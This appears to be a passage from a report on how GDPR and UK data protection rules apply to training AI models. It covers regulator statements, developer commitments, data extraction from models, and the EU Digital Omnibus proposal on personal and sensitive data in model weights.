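In a statement on 4 December, DPC (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages collected through AI agents. These programs carry out tasks for a user and may have access to the user's e-mail. The DPC said that such training would break the GDPR and would also affect people who had only written to someone who uses an agent. It reminded the public of their right to opt out of AI training. The statement covers what data companies may use for training and doesn't discuss whether weights are personal data.

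The ICO obtained broader commitments in October. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Their commitments include clearer information about training, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO said it would monitor their progress.

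It also said it was seeing more reports of people extracting training data from models, possibly including e-mail signatures and passwords. These reports weaken Hamburg's claim that extraction takes disproportionate effort, because the legal test depends on the technology available at the time.

The ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a model already trained on them is still an open problem (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, a consultant's article). This is in tension with its earlier position that developers must have a way to carry out requests for the trained model. The ICO has kept the requirement without insisting on a method, and describes its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". Jameson's *Mind the gap*, a lawyer's comparison, finds that British and EU expectations broadly agree but differ in practical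 detail, in the documents they require and in their treatment of sensitive data.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change the law before its courts interpret it. The Digital Omnibus, as the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else has such means.

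The Commission based its proposed definition on the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* two months earlier, which held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone in every case. Under that definition, a company that downloaded a model to summarise invoices could argue that it had no realistic way of identifying anyone in the weights. The developer would find this harder to argue because it has the training corpus. The change now looks less likely because member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

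The original proposal also directly addressed sensitive data, such as details of health or religion, that end up in AI models despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data in its corpus or model would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching other people.

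That rule would conflict with Hamburg's theory because it assumes that a model can contain personal data. It would also give developers much of what they asked for in the British and German consultations, by accepting suppression where deletion is too difficult. The rule does not specify how effective the suppression has to be, and much would depend on whether a regulator expected it to withstand hostile prompts.

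Privacy campaigners object to the EU's plans more generally. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reports that Schrems warned everything people have entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. The Commission says the package would simplify the rules and make them clearer for business.

The fallback for sensitive data would not settle Pruitt's case, because a home address is not sensitive data under the GDPR. Her request would still come under the ordinary right to erasure, which has no special rule for data in a model's weights.
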